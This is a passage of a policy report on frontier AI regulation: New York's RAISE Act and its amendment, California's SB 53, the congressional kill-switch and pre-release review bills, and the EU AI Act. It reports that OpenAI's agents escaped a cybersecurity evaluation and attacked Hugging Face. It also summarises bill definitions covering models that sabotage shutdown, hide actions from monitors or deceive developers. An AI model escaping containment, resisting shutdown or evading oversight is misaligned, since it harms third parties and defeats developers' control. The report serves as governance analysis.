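The Biden White House obtained similar promises in 2023, when leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what models could do. Sixteen companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its conduct.

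OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company may protect its weights well and say little about it, partly because details could help a thief. The scores therefore measure accountability better than conduct. They also can't show whether a company would keep a promise that meant giving up a product launch, since none of the 2023 commitments required a company to hold back a model.

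The same difficulty would affect a study of the 2026 accord, because the accord's auditors report to board committees and its terms do not require the findings to be published. Wang and her colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

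## New York's deployment ban and the state laws that passed without one

The federal review and the White House accord both depend on developers' consent. In June 2025, before either existed, New York's legislature passed a bill to bind developers without their consent. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, would have banned the deployment of frontier models that were too dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators rewrite it, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 does not include the ban. California had passed a frontier AI law without a ban in September 2025, and Illinois later did the same.

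### What the ban said

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that the legislature passed, contains the ban in a single sentence, which says that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

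The bill would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction (an order to stop) and a fine of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Developers would also have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A developer would have judged first whether its model was too risky to deploy, and the attorney general could have disputed that judgment in court. The bill does not limit the ban to models that the developer itself determines to be too risky, although MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* described it that way.

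The bill also covered much internal use. It defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for training or developing that model, evaluating models and complying with the law. Read literally, the definition covered a developer that used a finished model to help build its successor. Neither the federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined nor California's law goes that far.

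The ban had two serious weaknesses. The bill did not define an unreasonable risk, so a developer could not have known in advance which models the ban covered. It also did not require any review before release. The attorney general would have had to learn about a dangerous model and persuade a judge to block it before the launch, or else sue afterwards, which would be too late if the developer had already published the weights.

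### How the ban disappeared

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in its first draft from March, contained the same ban but had tougher enforcement. It would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The maximum fine was 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. A developer that had spent $1 billion could have been fined up to $50 million for a first violation. By June, legislators had dropped the audits and replaced the percentages with fixed amounts, but left the ban unchanged.

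The bill still contained the ban when Hochul signed it on 19 December. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* summarises the enacted text as prohibiting deployments that pose a risk of critical harm. But Hochul had made her signature conditional on a deal with legislators to amend the law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the whole article, with no provision specifically striking out the ban. The new article omits the ban, the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment, and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction under the act.

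Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original law was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, so the ban may technically have been in force for about a week. That would have made little practical difference, since every developer knew the amendment was coming.

Hochul is the only person on record as requiring the changes. In her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Her objection was to the bill as a whole, and the amendments addressed it by bringing the bill close to California's law. The act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, announced that it had passed despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms," in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed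 Into Law* (2025). His statement is evidence that companies fought the bill, but not that any of them asked Hochul to remove the deployment ban.

Her objection to the ban was fair, because "unreasonable risk" is vague. But legislators could have answered it by defining the risk or letting a regulator define it. The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. The additional requirements the act mentions for those rules concern reporting and publication, so the office would struggle to reinstate a ban on its own.

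### What New York and California require instead

California had made a similar retreat a year earlier. Its SB 1047 of 2024 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied heavily against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, turned their recommendations into SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor."

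The new bill left out SB 1047's provisions on developer liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbyists then won further concessions.

| | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, as amended in 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before release | Publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place, and hold the model back if the risk is unreasonable | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on the model, and file a disclosure statement | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on the model |
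| Who can stop a dangerous release under the act | A court, if the attorney general asks | Nobody | Nobody |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This is formally a limit on deployment, but the statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and contains nothing about what the model can do. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

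The amendment also changed which developers the act covers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a developer now counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, whereas the earlier test was its spending on computing power. Only large developers face the fines for breaching the safety duties, and a company that trains a very capable model and gives the weights away may earn too little to qualify as large. The 2025 text also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing power. The new text omits this provision, so a distilled copy could escape the rules that apply to the original.

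The new text is broader in other respects. It lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and its list of dangers includes a model that evades its developer's control. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the state also no longer has to show that a harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions.

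Illinois's SB 315 follows the California model and adds audits, which begin in 2028. An auditor can discover that a developer has ignored its own framework, which the public could otherwise learn only from a leak or an accident. New York dropped a requirement for thorough audits from its bill before passing it. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, listed every failure to comply, and signed a report that the developer had to publish.

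OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress build the three states' laws into a federal framework, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A company might want this to face one set of rules instead of several, but it would be unlikely to ask for it if the rules threatened its launches.

### How a framework that the developer writes can bind it

Both laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's law lists ten subjects the framework must describe in detail, including the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company.

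Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that helps novices make a pathogen until the model's filters have passed a certain test. If the developer releases such a model without running the test, it has broken the law, and the attorney general can sue. If it also claims to have followed its framework, that false statement is a separate violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A voluntary policy such as Anthropic's has neither consequence.

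The developer can avoid the problem by rewriting the framework before it releases the model. In New York it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The wording seems to let a developer relax a rule, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later, though a court might not accept this if the published framework still contained the old rule.

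A developer can also write a vague framework. New York's law requires developers to describe their thresholds but does not say how strict the thresholds must be. A developer can be fined for breaking a precise promise, so the law gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic has already separated the document it files under California's SB 53 from its more ambitious voluntary policy.

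The fines are also small. The law's revenue threshold is $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company covered. In the two-developer game, a penalty of that size would hardly change either developer's choice.

The duty still makes it illegal for a developer to drop a published safety rule quietly. The developer must announce the change and defend it, and the main penalty is then damage to its reputation, as it was when Anthropic dropped its pledge.

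### SB 53's first year

California opened an investigation into OpenAI in August 2026, after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and subpoenaed the company at the end of September. The California Attorney General's office says in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state is also monitoring whether the wider industry complies with California laws.

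California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

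He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could restrict a developer far more than a $1 million fine. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

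The state has yet to prove its claims, and a nuisance case could last for years. But the suit treats a company's public assurances about safety as possible deception, as the framework laws do. A published framework would give a court a more precise list of promises to compare with what the company did.

New York's original ban might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and the bill exempted evaluations. The original reporting rule fit the attack better. It required a report within 72 hours when a model's unrequested behaviour was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline, but a loss of control now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, though OpenAI and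 the state could dispute whether the attack falls under it.

### Whether disclosure should come first

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with thirteen authors, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime: companies design their own precautions and disclose the results, and the state checks them. One author has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services.

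New York's ban would have required a judge to decide whether a risk was unreasonable when experts disagree about how to measure it. Anthropic's own biology trial, for example, gave ambiguous results. Courts decide what is unreasonable in ordinary negligence cases, but mostly after an accident, when they know what went wrong.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, accepts that leaving AI unregulated is unlikely to work. But in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that no single licensing body could handle the full range of risks, and that licensing would concentrate too much power and attract political pressure. He would have private organisations verify developers' safety claims. His objection to licensing is weaker against the RAISE Act, which required no licence and let developers launch any model unless the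 state could persuade a court to stop them.

Competition is another reason to be cautious about deployment bans. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that a permanent block on advanced models is unworkable while Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. In theory, New York could have fined a Chinese laboratory, but it would have had trouble collecting the money.

States also worry about driving companies away. AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A governor who relies on that income has a strong reason to avoid a ban. But a developer could not have escaped New York's ban just by moving its head office, because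 the ban applied to any frontier model deployed or operating in the state. It would have had to give up its New York customers, including Wall Street banks, and few developers would do that to avoid a rule that affected only their most dangerous models.

The argument against relying on disclosure is that nobody may be able to act on the evidence. If a developer's own report showed that its next model could help kill thousands of people, neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act would let an official delay the launch. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* for mandatory vetting to determine whether a model is safe to release, and points out that the United States has long regulated other products before they reach the public.

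A state without that power has to rely on laws written for other purposes, as California does in its nuisance suit. The suit can address the danger only after an attack has happened, and nuisance law gives developers little idea of what they must do before the next release. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticise the federal government for governing AI in the same way, and want Congress to create an expert agency that enforces safety testing.

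Disclosure and a ban are also compatible. The bill New York passed in 2025 had both, and the test records it required would have helped a court apply the ban. Legislators who found "unreasonable risk" too vague could have kept the injunction for a narrower case, such as a model that had crossed a danger threshold in the developer's own framework and was being released without the safeguards the framework promised. Developers would still have chosen their own thresholds, but a court could have enforced them before the model was released.

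## Bills in Congress that would let the government stop a release

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress worked on proposals that would let the government stop a release, which neither the state laws nor the voluntary federal review can do. Two House bills would let a cabinet secretary shut down a model, and a third would make developers wait while the NSA examined it. Three senators have been negotiating their own bill, and Anthropic has drafted one and taken it to lawmakers. None of these five proposals seems to have become law by December 2026.

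### Where the five proposals stand

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, developed from the Great American AI Act, a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill has six sponsors, three from each party. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees, with no further action recorded by early September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee session in September to amend the bill and, after the Hugging Face attack, new language on containing AI agents.

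Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Lieu introduced it in the House on the same day that the FRONTIER Act was introduced. He said in August that Congress needed to pass it before the end of the year because AI models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

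Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee.

The Senate draft comes from Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September, Semafor called it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk (2026), a financial headline service, later relayed a report by the news site Punchbowl, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold.

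Anthropic confirmed in autumn 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill, after *Politico* reported on it. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. In November Gottheimer was already discussing what the next Congress might do.

For the last three proposals in the table, the terms are those that journalists have reported.

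| Proposal | Models covered | Trigger | Decider | Time limit | Default on silence | Penalty | Judicial review | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Present or impending risk of harm to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | The order lapses | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | State rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
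| AI Kill Switch Act | Built with over $100 million of computing power, at firms that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them | An incident that has already occurred outside testing | Homeland Security Secretary | None | The order stays in force | Up to $20 million a day | Federal appeals court in Washington | None |
| American AI Security Act | Foundation models that meet criteria set by Commerce | First release, or release after a substantial modification | NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer may release | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
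| Senate draft | The most advanced models | Government judges the model unsafe | Federal government, body not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Challenge in federal court | Yes, scope not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Imminent threat to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Not reported | No suspension until the judge orders one | Not reported | A judge decides at the start | State rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

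### What has to happen first

Under Anthropic's draft, the threat has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the threat was imminent, which is hard when the evidence is unclear. A judge who saw only results as ambiguous as those of Anthropic's biology trial would probably refuse to stop a release.

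The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figures but requires less urgency. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. The risk must therefore be present or close, but the disaster itself could be months away. Commerce could act against a model that gave novices real help with a pathogen, even if nobody was known to be making one. It could also act before release, because the power covers development and internal use.

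The FRONTIER Act's trigger also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so a model that helped thousands of criminals commit small frauds would not qualify. The $1 billion must be property damage or loss, and the bill excludes falls in share value. It is unclear whether business lost while companies' computers are down would count, although that may be the largest cost of a cyberattack.

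The bill also excludes the risk from information that the public can find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model." Anthropic argued in June that other companies' models could reproduce what Fable had done. To use this exclusion, a developer would instead need to show that the information was available in a source such as a textbook or website. The developer might still argue that help from a free rival model is publicly available, since the definition covers only assistance with weapons that is not publicly available.

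The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets the Homeland Security Secretary act only after deciding that a covered incident "has occurred." There are four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
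- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires any harm. A customer service model that hid one trivial action from its monitor would meet the third condition, so the secretary would have wide discretion once a model was in use. The main restraint is that the order must be proportionate to the incident. For example, the secretary could suspend particular accounts and leave the model running for everyone else.

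The same bill does very little before release. It excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing," where a model's faults are most likely to appear first. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of results in internal safety tests, and Homeland Security could not have used those results to order the cancellation under the bill. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers the Hugging Face attack, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left the environment they were being tested in.

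To be covered, a company also has to offer its system to others through a hosted service or similar means. A developer that used its models only for its own research would be exempt, however capable they were. The text is less clear about a company such as OpenAI, which sells some models and keeps others in-house, because an incident with an internal model might still count once the company is covered. A developer that only published its models' weights would probably be exempt too, unless Homeland Security used its power to revise the definitions.

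The American AI Security Act would require a review of every covered model before release, even without evidence of danger. Developers would give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers could generally deploy a model only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations. Of the proposals with known terms, this one comes closest to a rule that holds every developer at the same point. An emergency order, by contrast, applies to one developer at a time, so that developer's rivals can keep selling similar models until the government orders them to stop too.

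### Acting fast and hearing the developer

A secretary can act faster than a court but may act on weak evidence or for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act tries to manage this by letting Commerce act first and justify itself later:

1. The Commerce Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination of risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the secretary finds that there is no time.
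2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. Commerce must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request, show the developer all the information it relied on, and prove that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. If Commerce rules against the developer earlier, the order lapses seven days after the ruling unless a final order replaces it.
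4. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. Commerce can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

A developer that waits until day 10 to request a hearing could get its ruling on day 40, which would leave Commerce five days to issue a final order. Without a renewal, the two orders could keep a model offline for at most 135 days.

No court can review a provisional order until Commerce issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore impose and lift an 18-day shutdown like June's without defending its evidence before a judge. The shutdown might also end before the hearing takes place, and the secretary can choose the officer who conducts it.

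The bill would still improve on the June order. Commerce would have to describe the danger, say what would end the order and identify any fix that could work. Congress would receive a copy within three days.

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to rule before a model could be suspended. Only the Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington for a suspension. This would give the developer an independent hearing before it lost any sales. Judges can rule within hours in an emergency, but Commerce would first have to assemble persuasive evidence, some of which might be classified.

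A delay of a day or two matters less for a hosted model than for one whose weights the developer is about to publish. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so they would not apply to an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights.

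The Kill Switch Act gives the developer less protection. A developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, which has no expiry date. The bill does require Homeland Security to consider how shutdowns could disrupt critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and to consider milder steps such as slowing a model or moving users to an earlier version. Abruptly shutting down a model that a hospital relies on, for instance, could itself cause harm.

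The FRONTIER Act is also meant to keep the government from bypassing these procedures. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the act. But officials could cite a different ground, such as the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which was part of the basis for the June letter. According to The News International, Anthropic's draft has a broader bar on other agencies.

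### Who examines the model

The Commerce Secretary cannot judge a model without technical help. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security, who would license private organisations to assess developers. The assessments would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and would cover internal use of models. The organisations would report at least every six months, and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

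Each developer chooses its assessor, which gives assessors a commercial reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires the under secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if the models it verified prove inadequately safe, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Anthropic's draft also uses outside evaluators and a 72-hour deadline. It lets developers pay the evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, though an evaluator may still worry about losing its next contract.

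Gottheimer said in November that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Senate draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block models it judged unsafe. Senate negotiators also disagreed over who would run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

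Private assessors could probably hire specialists faster than the NSA, but the NSA knows more about what foreign attackers can already do. A mixed system might use both, but someone who answers to the president would still make the final decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary must consult the under secretary but can overrule them, whether to stop a model the specialists consider safe or to leave a dangerous one on sale.

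### When the government misses its deadline

The American AI Security Act lets a developer release its model if the government fails to finish the review on time. This prevents the agency from blocking a model simply by not reviewing it. It also means the NSA's capacity limits how many models it can block. Suppose the NSA can review two models at once and takes the full 60 days for each. It can then complete about 12 reviews a year, so if developers submit 18 models in a year, about six can be released without a completed review.

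A staff shortage would matter most when several developers released models in the same month, which is also when competition is most intense. Substantial modifications need a review too, so the number of submissions could grow quickly. A developer might gain by sending the NSA a complicated model late in a busy period. Khan sees the same weakness in OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules, because a review that lets developers release when the evaluator is late binds them only if the evaluator has the capacity to finish on time.

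If a model instead had to wait until the NSA finished, officials could stop any release by not finishing, without giving a reason, and a court might have no decision to review. A developer with a harmless model could lose months because the agency was short of analysts. Sixty days is already about half of the best closed models' estimated lead over open-weight ones. Congress could shorten delays by funding more reviewers or by giving developers a quick way to ask a judge for a deadline.

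The Kill Switch Act applies the stricter default to requests for reconsideration. If the secretary doesn't answer a developer's request within five days, it fails and the order remains. That seems reasonable for a short emergency, but the bill's orders have no time limit, so only the secretary or the appeals court could end one.

Under the FRONTIER Act, inaction by the Commerce Department mostly favours the developer. If the department fails to rule after a hearing, it cannot issue a final order, and the provisional order expires. It also cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. When an assessor reports an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary only has to consider an order. The bill sets no deadline for that decision, so the model can stay on sale in the meantime.

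### A fixed fine and a growing company

The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million a day would be a much smaller share of revenue for OpenAI than for the smallest company the bill covers. *Axios* reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from Reuters. That is about $192 million a day, so the fine would be roughly a tenth of OpenAI's daily revenue. The smallest company covered has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, and the fine would be about 15 times that daily amount.

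OpenAI might therefore make money by defying an order if it considered only the fine. Suppose it keeps half of its revenue after paying to run its models. It would then lose more by obeying than by paying the fine if obeying cost it more than about a fifth of its sales. Losing that much is possible with a flagship model, but not with a minor product or one whose users would accept a substitute. The company earning $500 million would always lose money by defying an order. To be as great a burden on OpenAI, the fine would have to be $2.8 billion a day.

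A fixed fine therefore deters the companies with the smallest market share much more than the leader, and its effect on any company shrinks as that company's revenue grows. Tying the fine to revenue would solve this. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed in June to base penalties on global annual revenue and raise them for repeated violations. The press accounts of Anthropic's later draft bill do not specify a penalty.

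The FRONTIER Act's fine is half as large, at $10 million per violation per day, but the bill adds prison terms of up to 10 years for anyone who wilfully violates an order or directs someone else to. The attorney general can also ask the court for an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm. These sanctions would probably matter more to OpenAI or Anthropic than the fine, partly because executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty of its own. Homeland Security can impose that act's fine only after notice and a hearing, although it can also ask the attorney general to sue.

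### What would happen to state laws

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been one of the main obstacles to a bill. Congress can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which does not. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have displaced state AI laws for three years. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI did not support it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because it would displace so many state laws.

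The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June draft. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, contrasts this list with the June draft's blanket approach. A court might read "new" to exempt laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

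Supporters argue that a model is the same product in every state, so developers should not have to follow several versions of the same rule. A press release from Rep. Obernolte's office promises "a single, clear national standard." The exchange also looks favourable for anyone who wants the government to be able to stop releases, because none of the three state laws includes that power. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue over breaches of the disclosure and assessment duties. States would also keep their general laws, so California could still bring a nuisance suit like the one against OpenAI.

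The case for a floor is that a federal power depends on an administration willing to use it. An indifferent Commerce Secretary could decline to issue orders, and states would have lost the disclosure rules that might reveal the danger. Timing is also a problem, because the FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, while its preemption clause has no delayed start. If that clause displaced SB 53 immediately, California developers could go months without a legal duty to follow a published framework.

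The bill might leave states more room to ban a release than to require a report on it. Its audit clause would probably prevent a state from requiring an outside body's approval before launch. But a ban like New York's original one, which required no such approval, does not clearly fall within the three subjects, so the courts would have to decide whether it does.

Anthropic has also moved between these positions. In June it asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026). Anthropic's draft would displace some of those state laws in return for federal testing and a power to stop releases. The two positions are consistent if the federal law is strong enough, but Anthropic and its critics may disagree about whether it is.

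### Companies that write their own thresholds

Anthropic would be subject to the bill it has drafted. Critics object that the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is so high that the government could rarely use the power, but also that only rich companies can afford strict rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that the company's proposals would lead to accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance.

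The figures are weak evidence that Anthropic tilted the rules in its favor, because the FRONTIER Act and New York's amended law use the same ones. Anthropic's June proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would also have covered models trained with as little as a tenth of the computing power that the FRONTIER Act requires. It applied only to developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual research spending above $1 billion, so it would have spared small companies most of the burden.

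Anthropic's interest is easier to see in its draft's requirement that officials go to a judge before they could take a model offline. This would protect every developer from arbitrary orders, a danger Anthropic has already faced. Quartz reports that the threats covered by the June framework included AI that speeds up AI research, while press accounts of the draft bill mention only biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the bill omits automated AI research, it leaves out the capability on which Anthropic's own commitments to delay depend.

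Company spokespeople call the draft "sensible" and say it would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments," according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Legislators need technical advice from developers, who know their own models best, but legislators could still let an independent body set and revise the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise, but not lower, the amounts of computing power, revenue and spending at which the law applies. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

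Foreign developers could make any of these bills less effective. The FRONTIER Act applies to developers operating in US or foreign commerce, but the Commerce Department would struggle to enforce an order against a lab with no staff or assets in the United States. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer as saying that mandatory reviews would help the country "win the race the right way." His separate China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. American companies and private users could still download those models while a US developer waited for the NSA's review.

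## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw a model

The European Union already has the kind of power that Congress was still debating in December 2026. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in every member state. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can use the act to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. But developers don't need approval before release, so they can launch a model first and argue with the Commission afterwards.

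### From classification to recall

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

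Computing power is easy to check, and a developer usually knows before training begins whether a model will cross the threshold. The Commission can amend the threshold as hardware and training methods improve, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise theirs. Crossing the threshold triggers further duties but doesn't stop a release.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the threshold, which can be long before launch. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties also cover open-source models with systemic risk.

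The developer does all this work itself. The Commission receives the notification but issues no permit, and the act sets no waiting period before launch. If the Commission does nothing, the developer may release the model. To intervene, the Commission has four main powers:

1. It can request documents and information. Under *Article 91*, the developer must supply them by a stated deadline.
2. It can evaluate the model, using its own staff or independent experts, if the documents are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 92* lets it request access to the model, including the source code.
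3. It can request measures. *Article 93* lists complying with the act, reducing a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
4. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or ignores any of these requests, under *Article 101*.

The Commission can request a model's withdrawal without first taking every earlier step. Under Article 93, it can request measures to reduce risk only after an evaluation, but it can request a withdrawal wherever this is "necessary and appropriate." A court would probably still expect good evidence for such a severe measure.

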